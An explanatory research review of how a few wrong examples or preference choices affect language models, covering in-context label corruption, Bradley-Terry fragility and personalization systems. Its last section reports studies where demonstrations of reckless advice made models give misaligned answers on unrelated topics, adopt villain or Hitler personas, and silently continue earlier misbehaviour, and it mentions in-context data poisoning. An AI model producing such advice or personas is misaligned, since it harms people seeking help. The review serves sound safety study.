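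The late, susceptible heads appear to be more general than the vulnerability heads. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the top 20 susceptible heads were the same for both tasks, compared with 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads. Masking ten susceptible heads identified on the word task improved accuracy on the operator task by 3.8% on average.

Masking may be a poor repair, because similar heads can be useful. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models examples of off-by-one addition, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. After 16 examples, Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters followed the new rule 86% of the time. When they replaced the outputs of six heads with those from a prompt about ordinary addition, the model always gave the ordinary sum. If susceptible heads work like these six, masking them might make a model resist bad examples partly by removing its ability to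 learn unusual rules.

A weak effect from masking doesn't prove that a head is unimportant, either. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) studied a related failure in Pythia-1B, a small open model, using prompts whose eight examples all had the same label. Replacing four heads' outputs with those from a prompt with balanced labels recovered 88% of the lost probability of the right answer. Switching off the heads that seemed to contribute most to the wrong label recovered almost nothing and lowered accuracy on the balanced prompts.

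### Why would a model follow the odd one out?

One possible explanation is copying. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) identified attention heads in late layers that attend to earlier examples similar to the query and copy their labels, even when the labels are false. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J, an early open model, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with false labels by an average of 38.9% over 14 datasets, and hardly affected accuracy on the correct prompts.

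Copying a label could explain an answer of "blue" on the word task, but it can't fully explain the operator task, where the model has to apply an operator to new numbers. Networks can also carry a rule from the examples to the query, as off-by-one addition shows. If one example resembles the query most, perhaps because it contains some of the same digits, the network might give its rule extra weight. Jiao and colleagues treated the examples as interchangeable, so their experiment can't confirm this.

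The same corruption also did different amounts of damage in different positions, which wouldn't happen if the models weighed all the examples equally. Masking vulnerability heads reduced the variance between positions by 12% to 23%, so uneven attention accounts for some of the effect. The worst position differs between models, as Qiu and colleagues found with film reviews, so putting the most trusted examples last would help some models and harm others.

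The models may also treat every example as intentional. The operator prompts didn't mention mistakes, and people rarely include an example they believe is wrong. *MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark that changes the rules of arithmetic, found that models treat a consistent but unfamiliar rule as meaningful rather than as noise.

That assumption could explain why a model gives weight to the odd example, but not why it applies that example's operator to a new question. If all four operator examples are intended, a simple rule that fits them is "add, except for 7 and 2", which still gives 9 for 6 ? 3. If the question mark can mean different things in different examples, addition is still the best guess because three of the four examples use it.

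Warning a model that some examples may be wrong doesn't reliably keep them from misleading it. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models ten examples, told them some might be noisy, and asked them to write a program for the underlying rule. In the cipher tasks, the wrong examples had random letters in their outputs, so they didn't support any particular rival rule.

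The effect of one wrong example in ten varied widely by model and cipher. On the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 50.0% to 24.3%. On the Atbash cipher, which reverses the alphabet, GPT-4o's rate fell from 48.0% to 34.7%. In one case, the success rate was the same with and without wrong examples, but the model's result changed between success and failure on 30% of the individual problems.

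### When the model already knows the task

Prior knowledge can protect a model from a wrong example. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and gives a probability for each option on a list. The tasks included sorting customer requests and choosing software tools, and Jev could do many of them without examples. On easy items, Jev chose the right option about 92% of the time when the prompt contained three correct examples of it. Mislabelling one of the three lowered that rate by 2.9 points, mislabelling two lowered it by 11.4, and mislabelling all three lowered it by 38.2.

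This pattern is much closer to what the odds formula predicts, because one mistake does little harm while correct examples and prior knowledge both count against it. The formula also predicts that a wrong label should do more damage than a missing one. In a related test, relabelling examples lowered scores by 13.1 points more than deleting them, averaged over one, two or three changes.

When several examples were relabelled, giving them all the same wrong option lowered the score by 13.2 points more than spreading them over different wrong options. Bodner had fitted a simple model that adds up the evidence for each option, and it predicted a difference of only 6.7 points. Jev therefore seems to give repeated mistakes more weight than simple addition would, even though it withstands a single mistake fairly well.

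Prior knowledge protects a model less when every label is wrong. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, flipped all the labels on film reviews and other texts. Without examples, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B classified 90.4% of one set of reviews correctly. With eight correct examples it scored 92.5%, and with eight flipped ones 47.4%. A single flipped example lowered accuracy by about 5 to 10 points on such tasks. With eight flipped examples, about half the model's answers matched the flipped labels, so it had neither kept the labels' ordinary meaning nor properly learned the new one.

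Wrong labels can lower a model's accuracy even when they aren't the majority. Halawi and colleagues gave GPT-J 40 examples and found that its accuracy was 28 points lower when all the labels were wrong than when all were correct, and 12 points lower when half were wrong.

The errors again arose in the late layers. With false labels, GPT-J's average accuracy over 14 datasets was 37.4%, but it rose to 47.7% when the researchers switched off the layers after the sixteenth. With correct labels, switching off those layers lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.0%. So with false labels, the network's answers were more accurate partway through than at the end. In operator induction, by contrast, the early layers contained no answer to recover.

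Liu found a case where the odd example was the most useful one. The task was to label descriptions of animals as "dog" or "cat", and the queries described dogs. When seven examples had the label "cat" and one had the label "dog", Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time. When the eighth label was also "cat", its accuracy fell to zero. The single "dog" label seems to have kept "dog" available as an answer. A system that automatically discarded the minority example would have removed the only sign that a second answer was possible.

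In all of these tests, an experimenter changed the labels by a simple rule. An attacker can choose changes more carefully. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024) describes attacks that use what researchers know about a model's hidden states, the internal vectors that represent the task, to make poisoned examples more effective.

### Do larger and newer models resist better?

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reported that small language models mostly ignored flipped labels, while large ones could follow them against the labels' usual meaning. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that flipped labels usually made predictions significantly worse in the Llama and Falcon models it tested. The more recent Llama model lost more than 40 points on film reviews.

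When all the examples have flipped labels, it's reasonable for a model to follow them, because the person may want the new meaning. A model could become better both at learning a rule that eight examples support and at ignoring one bad example in eight. Results on flipped labels therefore don't show whether larger models have a higher or lower breakdown point. In the experiment by Jiao and colleagues, the damage persisted across model sizes, but the largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

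More recent work confirms that larger models respond more to their examples. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models several examples that all followed a false scientific rule, with hints that the rule was only somebody's private theory, and then asked a question about the real world. They counted only answers that were true or that followed the false rule, and measured the share that were true. From the smallest Qwen3 model to one with 14 billion parameters, that share fell from 27.6% to 24.1%, while the score on an ordinary test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%.

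Newer commercial models did not all do better on the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash only 14%. All the examples in each prompt agreed, so these figures measure how readily a model follows its examples over its own knowledge, not how it handles conflicting examples.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much weight models give to a body of evidence by showing them a record of 64 coin tosses, adding 16 new ones and measuring how far their estimates moved. An ideal learner would give the old record a weight of 64 tosses. Nine open models that answered directly gave it a weight of only 20 to 53, so the new tosses moved their estimates too far. When three of the open models reasoned first, they wrote down the counts, added them up and gave the old record a weight of 58 to 67.

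Among the commercial models in that study, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the record a weight close to 64. GPT-6 Sol was less consistent. It gave a summary of the counts only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the full record, though both contain the same evidence. An earlier study, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), also found that larger and more capable models followed Bayes' rule more closely when revising their probabilities.

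These results suggest that the best models of late 2026 would follow the majority when one operator in eight is wrong, especially if they can reason before answering. But no published test appears to give general-purpose frontier models several correct examples and exactly one corrupted one. The closest is Bodner's study of decision models, in which the newer Jev 1.14 lost 3.7 points more to wrong labels than Jev 1.13 did on the same items.

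Coin tosses and operators are also easier to check than most of what people teach by example. A model can test each operator against eight sums and count the failures. But if the landlord marks seven messages about leaks as urgent and an eighth as "can wait", the model first has to decide whether the eighth contradicts the others, since that leak may have been minor.

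## Can one comparison overturn what a system takes a person to want?

Many people find it easier to choose between two replies than to write a good one. Instead of giving demonstrations, the manager who wants replies of about five sentences could pick one draft from each of five pairs. These choices are less definite than labels, because someone who usually prefers short replies may pick a long one that is friendlier or almost equally good. A system that learns from comparisons therefore needs a model in which people sometimes choose against their usual preference.

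### The Bradley-Terry model

Most systems use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. If the scores differ by log 4 (about 1.39), the higher-scoring option wins 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. Odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B and B beats C, each at 4 to 1, A should beat C at 16 to 1. Developers use this model to train reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during its training, and to rank language models on public leaderboards.

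In the smallest case, each pair contains a shorter and a longer reply that are otherwise alike, and the system has to estimate only the difference s between their scores. If the person picks the shorter reply k times out of n, the value of s that makes these choices most probable is

s = log( k / (n − k) ).

If a person picks the shorter reply in four of five comparisons, s is log 4, and the system predicts that they will pick the shorter reply 80% of the time. If they pick it in all five, the formula divides by zero. Every increase in s makes five unanimous choices more probable, so the best-fitting s is infinite, and the system predicts that the person will never pick a longer reply.

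Five choices can't justify that much confidence, so developers usually add a prior that favours small differences. The table shows the predicted chance of picking the shorter reply without a prior and with two bell-shaped priors centred on "no preference". The standard deviation is 3 for the wide prior and 1 for the narrow one. Each figure uses the most probable value of s.

| Choices of the shorter reply | No prior | Wide prior | Narrow prior |
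|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 94% | 76% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 77% | 66% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 59% | 56% |

With so few choices, the prior matters as much as the evidence. Five unanimous choices under the narrow prior give about the same prediction as four out of five under the wide one. If a system shortens its replies only when it predicts at least a 70% chance that the person prefers shorter ones, one contrary choice among the five stops it under the narrow prior but not under the wide one.

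In this table, reversing the direction of the preference takes three contrary choices out of five, as with the median. A single contrary choice can reverse it only if that choice carries more weight than the others or is the only evidence on some point.

### When a single choice has too much pull

Suppose the system estimates a strength w, the value of each sentence saved, and z is the number of sentences by which the chosen reply is shorter than the rejected one (negative if it is longer). During fitting, each choice pulls on w with a force of

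z(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the current fit gives to that choice. Since 1 − p lies between 0 and 1, a wrong choice between two similar replies has a limited pull, however surprising it is. But z has no limit, so a wrong choice between two very different replies can outweigh many correct ones.

For example, the manager sees five pairs of replies that differ by one sentence and picks the shorter one four times, so w is 1.39. In a sixth pair, one reply has five sentences and the other is the 50-sentence contract, and the manager clicks on the contract by mistake. The best fit for w falls to about −0.07, and the predicted chance of picking the shorter of two replies that differ by one sentence drops from 80% to 48%. With a 500-sentence contract, that chance would be 49.7%. The larger the outlier, the closer the prediction gets to 50%, which means no preference.

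The Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on the differences between options, and the same thing happens in logistic regression generally. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck proved in 2002 that extreme outliers drive its coefficients towards zero, never to infinity. This is harder to notice than a mean that grows without limit, because a check for extreme values would miss it. A prior centred on zero doesn't help, since it also pulls the coefficients towards zero.

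A wrong choice can also remove the order from the fitted scores when none of the options is extreme. Suppose the manager compares three drafts and picks A over B, B over C and A over C. These choices are consistent with a single order, so without a prior the fitted gaps between the scores are infinite. If the manager mistakenly picked C over A instead, the preferences would form a circle, and the best fit would give all three drafts the same score. No learner could tell from the choices alone which one was wrong, because reversing any one of the three would restore a consistent order.

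Real preferences can be circular too. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to data that don't follow it finds the closest approximation, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result depends partly on which pairs someone chose to show. They also find that the amount of data a system needs depends on how far apart the scores are and how well the comparisons connect the options. With a handful of choices, a single comparison can be all that connects two groups of options. If the manager has compared A with B and C with D many times but B with C only once, that one choice decides which of the two pairs ranks higher.

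### Which quality gets the credit?

Replies usually differ in several ways. Suppose a manager compares five pairs of replies. In four of them, the shorter reply is also the warmer one, and the manager picks it every time. These choices can't show whether the manager cares about length or warmth. In the fifth pair, one reply is short and cold, and the other is long and warm. The manager's choice in that pair is the only evidence of which quality the manager cares about.

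With the narrow prior on each quality, picking the short, cold reply gives shortness a weight of 1.08 and warmth a weight of 0.40. Picking the long, warm reply swaps the two weights. When the system later chooses between a short, cold reply and a long, warm one, its chance of picking the short one is 66% in the first case and 34% in the second. Without a prior, these figures would be 100% and 0%.

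The margin between "prefers short replies" and "prefers warm replies" is one, so a mistake in the fifth pair would mislead any learner that considers both. A developer could not detect the mistake by testing the system on more pairs in which the shorter reply is also the warmer one, because the prediction for those pairs is 81% whichever way the fifth choice went. Only pairs that set length against warmth would reveal the error, and two more of them, answered correctly, would raise the margin to three and outweigh it.

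### Two votes on a leaderboard

A few choices can matter even among tens of thousands. Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranked first.

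Checking every possible group of votes would take far too long. They therefore adapted approximate maximum influence, the method that Broderick, Giordano and Meager developed for checks like the one on the economics studies. It works as follows:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and pick two models with close scores, one inside the top group and one outside it.
2. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them, using a version of the influence function. The vote can involve any models, not only these two.
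3. Remove the votes that contribute most to the gap, up to a set share of the data.
4. Fit the scores again and check whether the order has changed.

The last step is exact, so every reversal the method reports is real. The method can miss others because the second step is approximate. With about 50,000 votes, the whole check takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

| Source | Judges | Comparisons | Removed to change the leader | Share |
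|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two human votes out of 57,477 put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. Both votes were losses by the second-placed version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The researchers used GPT-5.1 as a judge, and it classified both votes as atypical. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

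Upsets like these have a large effect because of the factor 1 − p. If a model usually wins 70% of its votes, a loss moves its score in proportion to 0.7 and a win in proportion to only 0.3. Suppose two models have each received 10,000 votes against the same opponents, and one has won 7,001 and the other 7,000. Putting the second model ahead would take removing two of its losses or four of the leader's wins.

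MT-bench was much more stable than the other platforms, which rely on whatever the public asks. Its designers wrote its 80 questions to separate strong models from weak ones, and experts supplied the human judgments. It also compares only six models. Rankings based on human votes were more fragile than those based on AI votes in most of the Chatbot Arena tests but less fragile on MT-bench, so the type of judge made no consistent difference.

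The Chatbot Arena result is mainly about near-ties. One vote moves a score very little in a large sample, but it can still reverse the order of two models whose scores are almost the same. In the same check, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team. Someone who picks the second-best model because of two odd votes still gets one about as good as the best. But the result does show that a large sample doesn't protect a conclusion that depends on a tiny gap.

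As with the landlord's majority vote, the number of changes needed to overturn a result depends on how far the evidence is from a tie. The Chatbot Arena and MT-bench results therefore don't show how fragile a handful of choices is. Two votes out of 57,477 are a tiny share of the evidence, while one choice out of five is 20%. The 2.7% for MT-bench doesn't mean that five choices are safe from a single error either. A person who picks shorter replies five times out of five is further from a tie, as a share of the votes, than the leading models on Chatbot Arena.

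### Learning one person's taste

A leaderboard combines the votes of many people, but a system that adapts to one person has far fewer choices to learn from. Several recent systems need only four to ten.

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model (three billion parameters) on more than a million choices by simulated people. The model repeatedly read a few of one person's choices and learned to favour the answer that person would pick next. When writing film and book reviews, it beat the original model 78% of the time with four choices and 80% with eight. Putting the same choices in the original model's prompt, without this training, gave win rates of 67% and 69%. In a study, 50 real people preferred the adapted answers 68% of the time.

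The main experiments didn't include a planted contradictory choice, and the training data contained few contradictions. Singh and colleagues discarded choices that changed when they swapped the order of the two answers. They also added details to the descriptions of the simulated people until the choices became consistent. The training therefore gave the model little practice at ignoring a mistaken choice, and real people are less consistent than the simulated ones.

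Singh and colleagues point out that N choices can distinguish at most 2ᴺ kinds of person, which is 16 for four choices and 256 for eight. A system that used all 256 patterns would have no protection against errors, because changing any one choice would produce the pattern for another kind of person. By the 2k + 1 rule, the system can tolerate one wrong choice only if every two patterns differ in at least three places, which limits it to 20 patterns with eight choices. For a fixed number of choices, tolerating more errors therefore means distinguishing fewer kinds of person.

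Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, gave small reward models four comparisons per person and tested whether the models' predictions changed when the "chosen" and "rejected" labels were swapped in some or all of the comparisons. They kept only cases in which every simulated person consistent with the new labels would want the opposite answer. Models that read the comparisons in their prompt changed a previously correct prediction in only 14% of these cases.

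Reversing the labels had little effect on a model of this kind because it had learned little from the original ones, so its stability isn't a strength. On one of the datasets, it predicted people's choices with 53% accuracy, compared with 50% for a model that had no information about the person. Telling it to pay attention to the labels raised the rate of changed predictions slightly on one dataset and lowered it on another.

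Wang and colleagues' method, preference-aligned test-time training, changes some of the model's weights for each person. For every comparison, it adds a term based on the network's vector for the chosen reply and subtracts one based on the vector for the rejected reply. The method changed its prediction in 78% of cases with reversed labels and was on average 3.9 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method.

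They also proved, for a simplified network, that reversing all the labels exactly reverses the shift in the model's prediction. The shift is a sum with one term per comparison, so the same formula covers a single wrong choice. If the four terms are equal, reversing one cuts the shift in half but keeps its direction. If the replies in one comparison closely resemble the new ones, its term may be larger than the other three together, and reversing it reverses the shift. Wang and colleagues didn't test a case in which one choice contradicts the rest and should be ignored.

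Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested random labelling errors in *PerSPL*. Their system uses 9 to 50 labelled comparisons from each new person to guess which responses in a large unlabelled collection that person would like, then trains on its most confident guesses. For new people, it was 0.3 to 2.6 points more accurate than the best competing method. When Xu and colleagues reversed up to half of all labels at random, the system's accuracy fell but stayed above that of its strongest competitor, with a lead of about 5 points when 40% of the labels were reversed.

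These errors affected everyone's labels, including those of the people whose choices trained the shared part of the model, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of one wrong choice by a new person. That error could spread to other labels, because the system uses each person's few choices to label many other responses. The confidence threshold may limit this, since a contradiction should lower the system's confidence in some of those labels.

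### Borrowing a prior from other people

A bell curve centred on "no preference" is a crude prior when a system has already served many people. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes a tutoring system that learns its prior from earlier students. It chooses among six teaching styles, such as formal proofs and worked examples. Each student asks 24 questions. For each one, the system shows two answers in different styles and records the student's choice.

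On students and topics not used in its development, the system removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing random pairs of styles, a little over half of what a fixed rule fitted to each student in hindsight could achieve. A language model simulated all the students. Their choices varied somewhat at random, but the main tests didn't deliberately include a wrong choice.

A prior of this kind protects typical people from their own mistakes but makes unusual people harder to recognise. Suppose 90% of earlier users preferred short replies, and people pick the reply they prefer 80% of the time. A new user who first picks a long reply still probably prefers short ones, at odds of 9 to 4, or 2.25 to 1. The system is right to discount that choice if it was a slip, but if the user does prefer long replies, the system is wrong until they pick a second one, which brings the odds to 16 to 9,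 or about 1.8 to 1, in favour of long replies.

### A wrong answer early in the questioning

A system can learn faster if it bases each question on the earlier answers. As in the game of twenty questions, each answer ideally rules out half of the remaining possibilities. The system could then find which of sixteen styles of reply a person wants in four questions, narrowing the list from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1.

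This procedure has no protection against errors. If the first answer is wrong, the system discards the right style along with seven others and asks its remaining questions about the wrong half. Later answers may not expose the mistake, since none of the remaining pairs includes the style the person wants. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the system finds the right style only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

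*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called UserAlign. It generates 20 written answers or 40 images and shows the person pairs of these to choose between. After each choice, it discards every set of preferences that would have favoured the other option. If none are left, it fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the choices instead. A mistaken choice can therefore trigger this fallback, but only if later choices contradict it.

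The system was tested with 960 participants. When people chose food suggestions by their own taste, they preferred the final suggestion to the model's default answer 79% of the time after five questions and 86% after ten. When the questions used random pairs instead, the figures were 73% and 77%. For images, the advantage over random pairs was smaller, 82% against 79% after 20 questions.

Pădurean and colleagues justify treating every answer as correct by noting that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short session. A more cautious version of their system, which allows for errors, needed many more questions. The original version also did well with simulated people who chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, most errors happen between options that are almost equally good, so discarding the better one does little harm. But an accidental click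 can happen on any pair, and they didn't test what happens when a single error of that kind is planted.

Repeating questions can correct such errors. In the example with 16 styles, suppose the system asks each question twice and asks a third time only if the answers differ. The majority answer is then right 97.2% of the time, so the system finds the right style 89% of the time instead of 66%. It needs about nine questions on average instead of four. If there isn't time to repeat every question, the system should repeat the ones that separate the most different styles, because a mistake between two similar styles matters less.

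Repeating a comparison helps only if the errors are independent. Someone who misread a question may misread it again, and someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent. Asking about a new pair that tests the same difference is safer than repeating the same pair.

A system can also lower an option's odds instead of discarding it, as a Bayesian learner does. At an error rate of 10%, one wrong answer puts the odds of the right style against a rival at 1 to 9, and two later correct answers bring them to 9 to 1. The system can recover this way only if it asks about that style again, so it must reserve some questions for options that seem unlikely.

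### A slip, a change of mind or a different situation

All of these repairs treat a contrary choice as an error, but the person may have meant it. Suppose the manager picks the short reply seven times and then a long one. The last choice may be a slip, or the manager may now prefer longer replies. The eighth customer may also have had a complicated complaint that needed a long reply, in which case the two preferences apply to different situations.

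The order of the choices helps to tell a slip from a change of mind. Suppose 10% of choices are slips and there is a 5% chance before each choice that the manager's preference has changed. If the manager chooses seven short replies and then a long one, the long one is about twice as likely to be a slip as to reflect a change just before it. If the next choice is also long, a change before the first long reply becomes about four times as likely as two slips in a row. If the long reply had come first and seven short ones had followed, the manager would now prefer short replies under either explanation, so the system wouldn't need to determine which was right.

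To recognise a different situation, the system needs to know what the choices were about. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 756 simulated histories, each with eight earlier conversations. One fictional user is a researcher who wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods with another. A model has to infer which preference applies to a new request. In some histories the user holds the opposite preference in another situation, and in others the user used to hold the opposite preference in the same situation.

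None of the ten models, the newest from early 2025, did well. Less than half of the preferences they inferred were correct, and they found less than 65% of the preferences they should have. Most did best when the user had changed their mind, apparently because the models relied heavily on the latest conversations, which in those histories contained the current preference. Giving the models only the relevant conversations raised their combined score by roughly 20 to 30 points, so choosing the right evidence was a large part of the problem.

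In CUPID, every contrary preference is genuine, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would recognise a slip. A model that follows the latest conversation would do well after a change of mind and badly after a mistaken click at the end. Even careful people can find such choices hard to interpret. In the tutoring study, two of its authors read the same descriptions of students and judged which of two answers each student would prefer. They agreed on only 70% of 204 comparisons.

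Two more questions can often distinguish between the explanations. If the manager again prefers a short reply for an ordinary customer, a general change of mind is unlikely. If the manager again prefers a long reply for another complicated complaint, choosing the first long reply was probably not a slip. If both happen, the manager probably wants short replies in general and long ones for complicated complaints, which a system that discards odd choices would never learn.

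## How far beyond the demonstrated task do a few examples reach?

A manager who teaches a system to write short replies would normally test it by asking for more replies. That test would not show whether the examples had also changed how the system answers questions about medicine or politics. A breakdown point measured only on queries from the demonstrated task would not show this either.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model (trained it further, which changes its weights) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that this effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when Betley's group presented the same code as material for a security course.

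In a paper posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without changing the weights.

### Bad advice that spreads

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* with two kinds of bad advice, risky financial tips and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. Each prompt gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight questions with bad answers, followed by one of 64 test questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored Gemini's answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excluded gibberish.

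Over ten sets of examples, 30.6% of the answers were misaligned after the financial tips and 32.3% after the sports advice. Some of the test questions touched on money or danger, but the rates were almost the same, 28.6% and 31.4%, on 35 questions unrelated to either. For instance, when asked about loneliness after a move abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. People who graded a sample of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them found slightly more misalignment than Claude had.

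The effects of fine-tuning seem to spread less evenly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that questions further from the training examples, as measured by the model's internal vectors before fine-tuning, were less likely to get misaligned answers afterwards. Liu and colleagues didn't measure distance this way, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The effect also depends heavily on the model. With the financial tips, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time and Kimi K2.5 only 1.6%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers from each of them per condition. A model with a true rate of 3% would give no misaligned answers in 32 about 38% of the time. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect with up to 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

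### Demonstrations, documents and earlier turns

The same eight bad answers had almost no effect when the prompt presented them as documents to consult. Over the ten sets, 0.6% of answers were misaligned for finance and 0.8% for sports. Liu and colleagues varied the framing of one set of financial tips to find out which part of the presentation mattered. Each figure in the table comes from 128 answers by Gemini.

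| Presentation of the eight bad answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, with the next answer left open | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as cases involving other people | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
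| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout therefore made no difference by itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model continues the behavior it sees in a demonstration but assesses the claims it reads in a document. An explicit instruction to continue makes the model treat the document as a demonstration. When the researchers paired that instruction with sound advice of the same length, none of the answers were misaligned, so the instruction alone is harmless.

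Fine-tuning offers a parallel. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training on human-written documents didn't reliably cause broad misalignment, while training on synthetic instructions and responses derived from the same content did. The synthetic versions also differed in wording, so the question-and-answer structure may not fully explain the difference.

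Chat systems label each message with its source, such as the user, the assistant or a tool like a search engine. Liu and colleagues placed the bad answers in real assistant turns or real tool output, with and without the instruction to continue. Without the instruction, the rate never exceeded 4.8%. The table shows the rates with it.

| Model | Bad answers as earlier assistant turns | Bad answers as tool output |
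|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 52.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 35.2% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 19.0% | 1.9% |

Grok followed the pattern only when it appeared to be Grok's own earlier behaviour, while Gemini followed it either way. Gemini's true rates may be higher than those measured. In a small sample of its answers from this test, a human grader judged all 11 given under the instruction to be misaligned, but Claude had flagged only two of them.

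A person can ask a system to follow bad examples without meaning any harm, for instance by pasting in an old conversation that contains careless advice and asking the system to carry on in the same way.

Newer models seem better at not continuing their own earlier bad behaviour. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested what models do when earlier assistant turns contain misaligned actions. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing them about 94% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, about 58%. But most models pointed out the earlier misbehaviour in fewer than 10% of cases, so a user might not learn that anything had gone wrong.

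### How many examples it takes

Two examples of bad advice were enough to affect Gemini. The table combines Liu and colleagues' results for different numbers of demonstrations with a related experiment from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless first-person facts about a historical person's life without naming the person. They then measured how often the model answered as that person when asked about its identity, averaged over 15 characters.

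| Examples | Misaligned answers after financial tips (Gemini) | Misaligned answers after false beliefs (Gemini) | Character adopted after life facts (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | not tested | 0% |
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% | not tested |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% | 50.4% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% | not tested |

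Liu and colleagues never tested just one piece of bad advice, so their experiments can't show whether one is enough. The nearest result comes from *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used examples based on the Terminator films, where a robot is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, one example was enough for GPT-4.1 to adopt the killer's character in about 44% of its answers. When the year was 1995, the rate was at most about 8%, however many examples the prompt contained. The year therefore accounted for much of the effect, and playing a film villain is different from giving reckless advice to someone who asked for help.

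Berczi and colleagues gave Llama individually harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life. The model began to adopt his character at around six examples and had adopted it almost completely by 15. On 38 questions about other subjects, its average alignment score fell from about 91 to 74. The character's fame matters a great deal. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, the model adopted some famous characters 80% to 100% of the time and never adopted some obscure ones.

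A switch of this kind can look sudden even if each example adds only a little evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe it with a version of Bayes' rule. If N examples all fit a certain character, then

log-odds of the character = b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the log-odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The model is as likely as not to act in character when the two terms cancel, at

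N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

If a character starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, with γ = 2 and α = 0.5, the tipping point is about 12 examples. One example gives the character a probability of 0.7%, four give 5%, eight give 22% and 16 give 75%. Someone who tests the prompt with four examples would see little reason to worry about 16. If the character starts at odds of 1 to 5 instead, one example makes it more likely than not.

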